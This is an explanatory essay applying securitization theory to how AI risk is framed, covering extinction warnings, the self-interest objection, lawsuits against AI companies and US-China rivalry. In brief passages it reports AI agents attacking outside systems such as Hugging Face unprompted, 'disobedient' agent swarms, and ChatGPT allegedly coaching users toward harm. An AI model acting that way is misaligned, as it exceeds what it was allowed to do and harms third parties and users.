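# Securitization theory and the framing of AI risk

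## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory, which comes from the study of international relations, describes how people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival and then accept measures they would otherwise reject. (It is unrelated to securitization in finance, which means turning loans into tradable assets.) Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen developed the theory between the late 1980s and 1998, which is why other scholars call them the Copenhagen School. Their early cases included the Cold War in Europe, pollution and national identity. A scientist who warns that artificial intelligence could end humanity, or an official who warns that a rival's AI could end the nation's independence, makes the kind of claim they studied.

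### How to widen "security" without emptying it

For most of the Cold War, security scholars wrote about military force. By the 1980s, many wanted to add poverty, migration, the environment and other subjects, while others wanted to keep the military focus. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* traces the theory to this dispute. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver complained that those who wanted to broaden the field had added to the list of things that needed security without reexamining the concept itself. In his view, they still assumed that security is a condition that exists before anyone speaks of it, and that more of it is always better.

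Wæver objected that a widened list of security issues has no clear end. His example was the work of Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who had tied security to the human needs for survival, development, freedom and identity. Almost anything can threaten one of those needs, so calling something a security problem no longer distinguishes it from other problems. He also had a more political worry. Over a century of use, the word "security" has come to imply a threat, a defence against it, and a state in charge of that defence. People who call pollution a security issue bring in those assumptions too, so reformers who only wanted more money for clean rivers might end up expanding the role of institutions they distrusted.

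Wæver asked what made military threats special and looked for the same structure elsewhere. He drew on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. A state at war faces a test that determines whether it will be able to decide anything afterwards, so every other question has to wait, and each side has reason to use everything it has. This structure doesn't depend on weapons. An economic collapse could share it if it would, in Wæver's phrase, "alter the premises for all other questions". A security problem therefore combines urgency, a claim to extraordinary means, and a danger that would leave the community unable to deal with anything else if nobody stopped it. Unemployment is serious but normally doesn't meet these criteria.

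Three years later Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the book that most later work cites. It combined Wæver's argument with Buzan's division of the field into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. In 1995 Wæver had held that the concept of security refers to the state and that "global security" was an unclear idea. The 1998 book also allowed for other things that need protection, as long as people spoke of them as dramatically as they spoke of national survival. Without that change the theory would be of little use for studying warnings about human extinction. Buzan and Wæver later introduced the term macrosecuritization for such warnings.

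### The parts of a securitization

Buzan and Wæver later defined securitization as a successful speech act through which a political community comes to agree that something is "an existential threat to a valued referent object", making it possible to call for urgent and exceptional measures (quoted in Stritzel, 2007).

The *securitizing actor* is whoever declares the danger. Baele and Thomson quote the 1998 list, which includes political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups. The *referent object* is what the actor says is in danger, such as a state, a people, an economy or an ecosystem, and others must recognise its claim to survival. The *threat* is what endangers it. (Later writers call this the "referent subject", but "threat" is better because it is harder to confuse with "referent object".) The *audience* is the people who must accept the claim before it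 has any force. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer with page references to the 1998 book, this can be the public or other members of a political, economic or military elite. The claim is meant to justify *exceptional measures*, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the use of force, which break or suspend rules that would otherwise apply.

Exceptional measures separate a securitized issue from one that is merely important. The 1998 book placed public issues on a spectrum. Non-politicized issues are at one end, where the state does not deal with them and there is no public debate about them. Politicized issues come next. They are part of public policy, and governments make decisions and spend money on them. Securitized issues are at the far end, and governments handle them quickly and in ways that may violate normal legal and social rules.

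In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Hansen and Nissenbaum pointed out that the first of these categories, non-politicized issues, is empty, because any public issue has already become a matter of policy or come to the public's attention, and states regulate nearly everything in some way. They redefined non-politicized issues as those that attract little attention from politicians or the media and that people manage by consensus and technical means. Politicized issues are closely scrutinized and disputed, with several policies on offer, but are not discussed in the language of threat and urgency. The redefinition is useful for AI, much of which is non-politicized in this sense. Hardly anyone argues about the machine learning in a spam filter, for example. AI and copyright is a politicized issue, since people argue about it a great deal but nobody proposes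 suspending normal political rules to deal with it. The redefinition also shows that officials can stop treating an issue as a security matter either by returning it to open debate or by quietly passing it to technicians.

### Saying and succeeding

To explain how talk can move an issue along that spectrum, the Copenhagen School drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed in lectures in 1955 that some sentences perform an act rather than describe something. For example, people marry by saying "I do" at a wedding, and name a ship by declaring its name. Austin distinguished between what a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying it (warning, promising, ordering), and what the words then bring about in the listeners, such as fear or consent.

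Wæver applied this to security. When a representative of the state calls some development a security problem, the sentence has the grammar of a description, but he argued that the speaker is using it to claim a special right to use whatever means are needed to block that development. Analysing such a claim therefore involves asking what it does and who gains the right it asserts, as well as whether it is true. The speaker does not have to use the word "security". Hansen and Nissenbaum find some ambiguity on this point, because the 1998 book allows that a metaphorical reference may be enough, while most of the theory leans towards explicit speech. Talk of "extinction" or of "losing control" could therefore count as a security claim.

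Speech acts of this sort can misfire, as a wedding does when the registrar is an impostor. Wæver's main case was the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe. He argued that for decades governments there had been able to present unwelcome change as a threat to the survival of the state, and then crush it. Reformers had to keep their demands below the level that would provoke that response, and much of East-West diplomacy in the 1970s and 1980s was bargaining over where that level was. This stopped working in 1989 because the ruling elites had lost confidence in their own story, and nobody wanted to be the one to call the country to order. Wæver concluded that the speech act always carries a risk for the speaker. A leader who declares that survival is at stake loses much more than a policy argument if no one follows.

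The theory's most important distinction is between a *securitizing move*, which presents something as an existential threat, and *securitization*, which happens when the audience accepts that claim. A researcher who collects a hundred alarming speeches about AI has found a hundred securitizing moves, but still needs evidence that an audience accepted them to show that securitization has happened.

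It is not entirely clear how much audience acceptance securitization requires. Hansen and Nissenbaum quote two tests from the same page of the 1998 book: whether an audience will "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed", and whether the threat has become prominent enough "to have substantial political effects". A threat can meet the second test without meeting the first, because a large new budget is a substantial effect but breaks no rule. The choice of test can therefore change the verdict on a case such as cyber security. The 1998 book treated the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempt at securitization that had no cascading effects on other security issues. Eleven years later, Hansen and Nissenbaum judged that cyber security had been successfully securitized, citing a presidential commission, a national strategy and a NATO-backed defence centre in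 Estonia. Much had changed in between, but these new institutions are evidence of political effects and do not by themselves show that anyone set aside a binding rule.

The Copenhagen School named three "facilitating conditions" that help a securitizing move succeed. The first is the form of the claim, which should follow a recognisable plot with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The second is the speaker's standing with the audience, which often comes from office but can come from expertise or reputation. The third is the nature of the threat, since it is easier to raise the alarm about things people already consider dangerous. Wæver's doubts about "environmental security" concern this third condition. Security as a field grew up around contests of will, in which one side tries to force another to submit, but no one intends a river to be polluted. Claims about AI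 vary in how well they fit this pattern. A hostile army equipped with AI fits it easily, an AI system that fails by accident fits it badly, and a system that pursues aims of its own falls between the two.

### An invented case, told twice

Suppose a country's interior minister tells parliament that AI agents can now break into the power grid's control systems. She says that they could shut the grid down for months, that the state would not survive a winter without electricity, and that only weeks remain to act. She asks for the authority to seize data centres without a court order and to keep AI safety test results secret.

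The minister is the securitizing actor, and her speech is the securitizing move, which follows the plot closely. The state is the referent object, and AI agents in the grid are the threat. The audience is Parliament, with the voters behind it. The exceptional measures are seizure without a warrant and secret testing.

In the first version, the grid operator's chief engineer testifies that staff can run the system by hand and that repairs would take days. Opposition members recall that the minister asked for the same power of seizure a year earlier to deal with tax fraud. Parliament rejects her request, sends the question of AI in the grid to the energy committee and sets aside some money for outside testing. Seizures still require a court warrant. People now argue about AI in the grid far more than they did before the speech, so the minister has helped to politicize the issue, but she has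 not securitized it.

In the second version she gives the same speech ten days after a neighbouring country lost power for a week and its investigators blamed an AI agent. The chief engineer sits beside her and agrees. Parliament passes her bill in two days without hearings, suspends the warrant rule for data centres and exempts the tests from the freedom of information law. Polls show that most voters approve. This is securitization by either standard. The claim took the same form both times, but this time the engineer improved her standing and people had just watched the threat on the news.

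Suppose that a month later the neighbour's investigators change their minds and trace the blackout to a corroded transformer. The securitization still took place. Likewise, the move in the first version of the story still failed, even if the agents really were inside the grid.

### Why "securitized" does not mean "false"

Securitization theorists do not judge whether a threat is real. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's 2011 statement that "securityness" is a quality "not of threats but of their handling". Calling AI securitized therefore describes how a community has agreed to deal with it, whether the danger is enormous, moderate or imaginary. Likewise, a finding that AI has not been securitized does not show that AI is safe, since people can fail to raise the alarm about a real catastrophe.

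Securitization theory does not imply that securitized dangers are exaggerated. Readers can easily get that impression, partly because of the examples that writers choose. Critical Legal Thinking observes that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments have securitized terrorism and accept road deaths as a fact of life. This is a fair example of how the treatment of a danger can be out of proportion to the harm it causes.

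Wæver also argued that "security" and "insecurity" are not opposites, because both imply that there is a security problem. They differ in whether somebody has a response to it. Where no one sees a problem of that type, people use neither word. So people can decline to securitize AI and still deal with whatever danger it poses by other means, such as liability law, safety standards or research funding.

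Although these scholars are agnostic about threats, they are not neutral about politics. Baele and Thomson report that the literature widely regards securitization as a harm to democratic life that obstructs long-term policy and puts the blame on convenient groups. Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" This preference for desecuritization is a value judgement, and a person can reject it and still accept the analysis.

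### Balzacq's objection

The theory had a central gap, which the invented case shows. If the words perform the act, the same words should have had the same result. They did not, because of the audience and events outside the chamber. In 1995 Wæver still wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", which gives the audience no role. The 1998 book made the audience's acceptance decisive but left much open, including who the audience is and whether it shows acceptance by voting, cheering or failing to object.

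Thierry Balzacq pressed this objection in 2005. According to Baele and Thomson, he offered "correctives" that gave the audience an active part in whether a securitizing move succeeds or fails, explained how the move's setting matters, and took into account the relative power of those involved. He saw securitization as a "situated interactive activity", closer to a negotiation than a pronouncement. The speaker has to start from what the particular audience already fears and knows, and the audience can bargain, demand proof or refuse.

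The objection is strong and bears directly on AI, where the same warning often reaches very different listeners. When a company's chief executive talks of catastrophe, the listeners may include legislators, who can change the law, investors, who can supply money, and newspaper readers, who can vote. Acceptance by one group does not imply acceptance by the others. If an analyst writes that "the audience" accepted the claim without saying which audience, readers cannot check whether that is true.

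Later scholars have responded in two ways. Most followed Balzacq and widened the theory. Some studied sequences of moves and counter-moves, in which opponents also speak. Others added images or the emotions that make an audience receptive, and those who take a practice-based approach looked beyond speeches to the routine work of officials. By 2011 Balzacq's definition included metaphors, policy tools, stereotypes and feelings that an actor may use to persuade an audience that something is critically vulnerable. Vuori instead stayed within speech act theory. He accounts for context by studying how securitizing speech can change the social and political situation. One attraction of his version is that it keeps responsibility with the people who speak.

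The wider version explains failed moves much better. In the minister's case, it directs attention to last year's tax-fraud request and to the engineer, which explain the failure. But it has a drawback that Wæver would recognise. If fences, databases, photographs and moods can all securitize, it is hard to say what would not count, and the problem of the endless list returns in a new form.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

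Officials prepare for many future dangers by drawing up scenarios, building reserves and requiring inspections, year after year, without involving a minister, setting a deadline or suspending a law. By the mid-2000s some scholars were suggesting that risk had in effect become the new security, with exceptional measures made permanent and aimed at hypothetical dangers. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry objected that the Copenhagen School's basic theory had barely accounted for this and proposed a separate logic for risk.

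Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote Corry to contrast securitization with riskification. Securitization in the original sense is a plan to defend something valuable against a threat that has a definite source, is serious and close, and calls for urgent action. Riskification is a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". The harm might come from many sources at some uncertain time, and there is no enemy to repel, so the sensible response is to make the referent object less vulnerable. Corry saw the two as parallel processes. Other scholars treat riskification as a type of securitization, hence the term "risk-based securitization". Both can be compared with ordinary politics, again using the example of the minister's power grid.

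| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger, as speakers present it | A definite and imminent threat to survival | Conditions that could one day produce harm | One problem among many |
| Aim | Block or defeat the threat | Reduce vulnerability and govern the conditions for harm | Settle a dispute over costs and benefits |
| Typical measures | Emergency powers, secrecy, force | Precaution, preparedness, scenarios, permanent programmes | Laws, budgets, open debate |
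| Likely effects | Fast mobilization, and less room for dissent | Lasting oversight and more influence for experts, often with no end date | Slower decisions that opponents can contest and reverse |
| AI in the power grid | Seizure of data centres without a warrant | Permanent licensing, incident reports, drills in running the grid by hand | A debate over whether cheaper electricity is worth some loss of reliability |

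The choice between the first two columns affects who gets the work and the money. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013), a working paper from a research project on climate and security, discussed the criticism that linking climate change to security may legitimise larger military budgets without addressing its causes. It also asked how anyone could "speak climate security" without supporting military actors. Risk-based securitization seems to be one answer, since its usual instruments are adaptation and resilience.

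The risk-based form can have lasting effects, so it is not simply the milder of the two. Corry wrote of "programmes for permanent changes", whereas an emergency power may expire. Morsut and Engen wrote of social engineering, by which they mean guiding the public towards a particular way of thinking about risk. Their own example also shows that the boundary between the two forms is unclear. They classify the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic as risk-based because the authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. But governments imposed lockdowns quickly, against an immediate danger, and suspended freedoms they must normally respect, which makes lockdowns much closer to the threat-based form. Openness and public consent cannot distinguish the two, because successful threat-based securitization also has the audience's consent.

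The boundary between risk-oriented securitization and ordinary politics is even harder to see. In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of securitization, and for its type, in how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for a changing climate. One unexpected pattern was risk-oriented securitization that officials presented as "business as usual". In *Climate adaptation in multi-level governance systems*, Barquet, Englund and Rhinard (2024) studied Sweden alone and asked whether its approach to adaptation reflected security, risk or normal politics.

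The finding about "business as usual" makes it hard to classify AI policy from speeches alone. A rule that requires developers to test their models and report accidents could be risk-based securitization or the kind of regulation governments have long applied to boilers and medicines, and the wording may be the same in both cases. A better guide is what opponents of the rule can still do. If they can argue in public that the tests cost more than they are worth, and can win that argument and get the rule repealed, the matter is still in ordinary politics, even if people discuss it in grave language.

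## Scientists and company leaders who warn of extinction

Most of the people who got newspapers and parliaments to discuss human extinction from AI were scientists, company heads and staff of small non-profits who held no public office. Unlike the invented minister, who could put a bill before parliament herself, they had to persuade others to act, and they disagreed about whom to persuade and what to ask for.

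### Five warnings

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote the letter's warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, gathered signatures for a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, senior Chinese and Western computer scientists, among them Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, began a series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and issued joint statements from them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks.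 Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace of development.

| Securitizing move | Speakers | Threat | Referent object | Audience | Measure requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI researchers, Elon Musk, other public figures | AI that outsmarts people and escapes control | Human civilization | AI laboratories, then governments | A six-month halt to training the most powerful models, with a government moratorium if laboratories refused |
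| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Extinction, by unstated means | Humanity | World leaders | "A global priority", with no particular policy |
| International Dialogues, from 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists | Loss of control and malicious use | Humanity | Governments, above all the US and China, and developers | Agreed red lines, emergency planning, ways to verify compliance |
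| Superintelligence call, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, celebrities, members of the public | Superintelligence | Humanity, and also freedom, dignity and national security | Governments and the public | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents |
| Slowdown endorsements, September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis | AI that speeds up its own development, and swarms of disobedient agents | The internet and the economy first, then society at large | Rival companies, Congress, foreign governments | Outside evaluators inside companies, shared limits on pace, agreements with China |

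The extinction statement names a threat but no point of no return and no way out, which probably explains why so many people could sign it. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

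The signatories of the pause letter and the superintelligence call did name a drastic measure, but banning a product through legislation is ordinary politics. The exceptional measures would come with enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out what a ban might require. The proposed agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen high-end AI chips outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would help to find the chips, and governments would forbid some kinds of research. A person could sign the October 2025 call without having any of this in mind, but it is hard to see how a worldwide ban would hold without similar measures.

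The September 2026 proposals seem milder. Amodei's first step is to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. His second, coordination among companies in democratic countries, conflicts with existing competition law, which generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei conceded that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Such an exemption would be a small exceptional measure. The third step is agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a ban on narrow uses, such as building biological weapons, was more feasible than a "speed limit" on self-improving models.

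The warnings also became more urgent between 2023 and 2026. The earlier signatories gave no date for catastrophe, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He was extrapolating from an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. By September 2026, speakers could therefore cite an incident that had already happened.

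### Where their authority comes from

These speakers relied on expertise, prizes and access for their standing because they could not rely on office. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on neural networks, and Hinton later won a Nobel Prize. Scher and colleagues introduce Bengio as the most cited living scientist before quoting his estimate of a twenty percent chance of catastrophe. However, LeCun thinks the extinction warnings are badly mistaken, so although a prize can help a scientist get a hearing in parliament, legislators can't use it to decide which laureate to believe.

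It is also unclear what the prizes are evidence of, since knowing how to train a neural network is different from knowing how power grids, armies and governments would respond to a dangerous one. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Several papers rested on speculation about machines becoming conscious, and few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. This is a fair criticism of the academic literature behind the 2023 warnings, but it applies less well to 2026 because the reviewers ran their search in September 2024 and left out the technical reports and online essays where much of the argument takes place.

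Company leaders have a different advantage: they see models before anyone else does. The audience has to trust their reports because outsiders usually cannot check them. Amodei has tried to protect that trust by criticizing other people's alarms. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the "least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024 had talked like preachers or science fiction writers and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

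Still, they are unusual securitizing actors, because an obvious reply to their warnings is that they could stop building AI. The officials in Wæver's examples said the danger came from others, such as reformers or a foreign power, and claimed the right to block it. Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and then co-founded a company to build it. In January 2026, Amodei listed AI companies among the dangers and, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports, called it "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job to say so.

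Company leaders who warn of extinction while building the technology say that stopping alone would not help. Musk has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. Amodei argues that if careful companies abstain, authoritarian governments will get the technology first. On this account, competition keeps each company from stopping, so its leader asks for a rule that binds all of them and claims a right to keep building in the meantime. This is close to the reverse of what Wæver described, because the speaker wants permission to continue the activity he calls dangerous.

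### The self-interest objection

Many critics think there is a simpler explanation for the warnings. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A company that warns its product could end civilization is also telling investors and customers that the product is very powerful.
2. Safety rules cost an established company less than they cost a newcomer, particularly if the established company already follows them.
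3. Those who raise the alarm get a hand in writing the rules, and they will propose rules that suit them.
4. The public should therefore discount what company leaders say about extinction.

The first step is plausible, though the evidence for it is circumstantial. Bareis and colleagues argue that famous technologists gain attention, political power and venture capital by making alarming claims. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". However, in November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that an AI catastrophe could do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, so Anthropic was hardly acting out of conscience, but such a warning is unlikely to attract investors.

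Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to turn regulation to their own advantage. But if large companies wanted rules that burden newcomers, they should have welcomed California's SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Critics can fairly answer that opposing the bill looks worse, because Altman had asked Congress for regulation the year before.

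The third step is the best supported. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that endorsing a slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Karpf objects to the embedded evaluators on practical grounds. Bank supervisors are effective because the law places them inside banks and backs them with heavy fines, whereas evaluators at Anthropic who earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf treats the plan as self-regulation. This is a little unfair, since Amodei also called on governments to require the same access at other companies, but Anthropic can choose its own inspectors until a government does so.

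The fourth step does not follow from the other three. A person can profit from a warning and still be right, and many people without the same motive give the same warning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry days before the September 2026 endorsements and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. The university scientists in the International Dialogues have no model to sell. Even Altman wrote his line about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed. All of these people have interests, since academics want grants and attention and a dramatic resignation attracts plenty of attention, but none of them gains from a rule that favours Anthropic.

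Warnings are also more credible when the speaker gives something up. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI also said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). These are expensive steps for a company that only wants publicity. But OpenAI made the statement about the pause after Florida had asked a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight, so legal pressure would explain the statement about as well as fear of the models.

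Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that good intentions bend towards commercial ambition, and notes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". This is a better argument than the four-step one. It gives people good reason to distrust a company's proposals for governing AI, but much less reason to dismiss its description of the danger.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

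A separate complaint is that extinction talk diverts attention from harms AI already causes. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) the philosopher Huw Price, who had helped run a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, asked why people shouldn't care about both. Flux connects the complaint to self-interest, arguing that a company gives up far less by calling attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harms it is causing now.

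The complaint includes a factual claim about how people think, which can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalization programme of Zurich's universities. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were.

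Reading catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms such as bias. They were also much more worried about immediate risks than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a limited capacity for worry, so that talk of extinction distracts them from present harms.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about governments. Someone answering a survey can worry about every risk at once, but a legislature has limited committee days and a regulator has limited staff. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas officials have heard these warnings for years from people they admire. Hoes put the result modestly in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present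 ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Evidence about institutions is scattered and mixed. Bareis and colleagues report critics' view that bills like SB 1047 pulled American debate towards speculative threats. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a manifesto from existential-risk campaigners with one from an enthusiast for faster AI and one from critics of present harms. They concluded that each narrows the policies that seem possible, and that the existential-risk manifesto pushes towards centralized control. However, they read only one text from each camp, and they also describe the European Union's AI Act as focused on present harms. In October 2026 eight American states raised both present harms and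 future risks in suits against OpenAI. They claimed that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, and asked courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it could align them with human values.

In 2000, Lene Hansen argued that the Copenhagen School finds security problems by looking for people who declare them, and so misses people who cannot speak or who would be in more danger if they did. One of her cases was women in Pakistan at risk of honour killing, for whom a public complaint could bring on the violence they feared. People harmed by automated decisions can be missed in a similar way. The Dutch tax authority used risk-scoring software while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many did not know that software had helped to single them out, and officials had little reason to listen to people they had already marked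 as cheats. The parents also lacked the political access of Bengio, who can get a hearing in almost any parliament.

Distance can also keep people from being heard. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the fears of wealthy countries set the agenda while AI-driven disinformation in places like Kenya gets less attention. Hansen's argument implies that an analyst who finds many securitizing moves about extinction and few about benefit fraud software has learned who can speak, and should not conclude that people affected by the software are safe. The argument does not show that the extinction warnings caused the silence, and the Dutch parents struggled to get a hearing years before the 2023 letters.

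### A speech in Strasbourg and a lawsuit in San Francisco

In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament, less than four months after it was published. She gave it the authority of high office, which its original signatories lacked, and so she was both a member of their audience and a new securitizing actor.

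Her proposals were much more moderate than the quotation. She wanted common international rules and an expert panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. In the same speech she offered European AI start-ups time on the Union's supercomputers, which is odd if she accepted that AI threatens human survival in the way that pandemics and nuclear war do. A year later Bengio became chair of a working group on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The scientists had gained access and influence, but nobody had broken a rule, so the effect was political and fell well short of exceptional measures.

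The second case began on 12 November 2026, when Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to public health or enjoyment. Their evidence includes both incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems and statements by the companies' leaders.

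Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that meanwhile "there will be great companies created". The lawyers add Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", Musk's talk of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper that considered harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Earlier in the complaint, they write of the companies' warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The plaintiffs accept almost all of this securitizing move and reject only the executives' decision to keep building AI.

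If the companies' lawyers say that the executives meant their warnings, they support the plaintiffs' account of the danger. Dismissing the warnings as careless talk would confirm what critics have said about hype, and Anthropic's shareholders might ask why the company put a similar warning in its prospectus. The lawyers could also argue, as Amodei has all along, that the danger is real and that careful companies reduce it by staying ahead of competitors. A judge would then have to decide whether that is true, or whether the question belongs to Congress. The plaintiffs have used a consumer protection law to bring a claim about human survival before an ordinary court, where the companies can contest the evidence and appeal if they lose.

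## AI as a matter of national survival in the United States and China

When Amodei argues that careful companies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, he draws on a different security story from the one in the extinction statement. In this story, the nation is the referent object and a rival state is the threat, while AI is mostly something the two compete for. Many who tell it hold public office or sit on commissions that advise Congress, so they are better placed than a prize-winning scientist to get the measures they ask for.

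### Why Beijing has to persuade anyone

Zeng (2021) argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the Chinese central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. A one-party state might not seem to need their agreement. Beijing did not have to persuade a parliament that the nation's survival was at stake when, between 2020 and 2022, it halted Ant Group's share sale at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion (Singer and Sheehan, 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*).

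The Chinese government can punish a company more easily than it can get one to invent something. Its 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make China a world leader by 2030, depended on provinces and cities to build research parks and on private firms to do much of the research. Describing AI as a security matter gives these groups a reason to contribute money and effort. This differs from Wæver's cases, in which officials wanted to escape rules. The Chinese government was bound by few such rules, and wanted enthusiasm from people it could not easily command.

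According to Zeng, the appeal drew on old anxieties about falling behind in technology, the Communist Party's concern about staying in power, and tension with other great powers. Some scholars took it up. *A Reshaped World*, by a group at Huaqiao University, argued that leadership in AI would help decide how power is distributed among states. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI companies rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, the year of the plan.

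However, the money is weak evidence that anyone accepted a claim about security, because local officials could carry out Beijing's plan for the tax revenue, without fearing any threat. The 2017 plan also called AI a "major strategic opportunity", and *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) reports that local governments pursued AI's economic potential at the expense of Beijing's security aims.

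Zeng also warned that securitization could harm the industry it was meant to help, by making it more inward-looking and nationalistic. Officials who see foreign technology as a danger may cut their own companies off from foreign capital, customers and research partners. Security rhetoric also makes foreign governments more suspicious of Chinese firms. Five years later, the evidence for this prediction is mixed. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chinese models have won many users abroad because they are cheap and increasingly capable. But in July 2026 officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and others whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models, the sort of step Zeng feared.

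### Defensive steps that alarm the other side

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe, and the second state's response makes the first feel less safe in turn. This can happen even if neither wants a conflict. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) applied the idea to generative AI. ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders anxious that they might lose a technological contest and that the chatbot might undermine official ideology. They responded by regulating generative AI while pushing Chinese companies to improve their own. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced a model close to the best American ones, leaders in Washington became anxious too.

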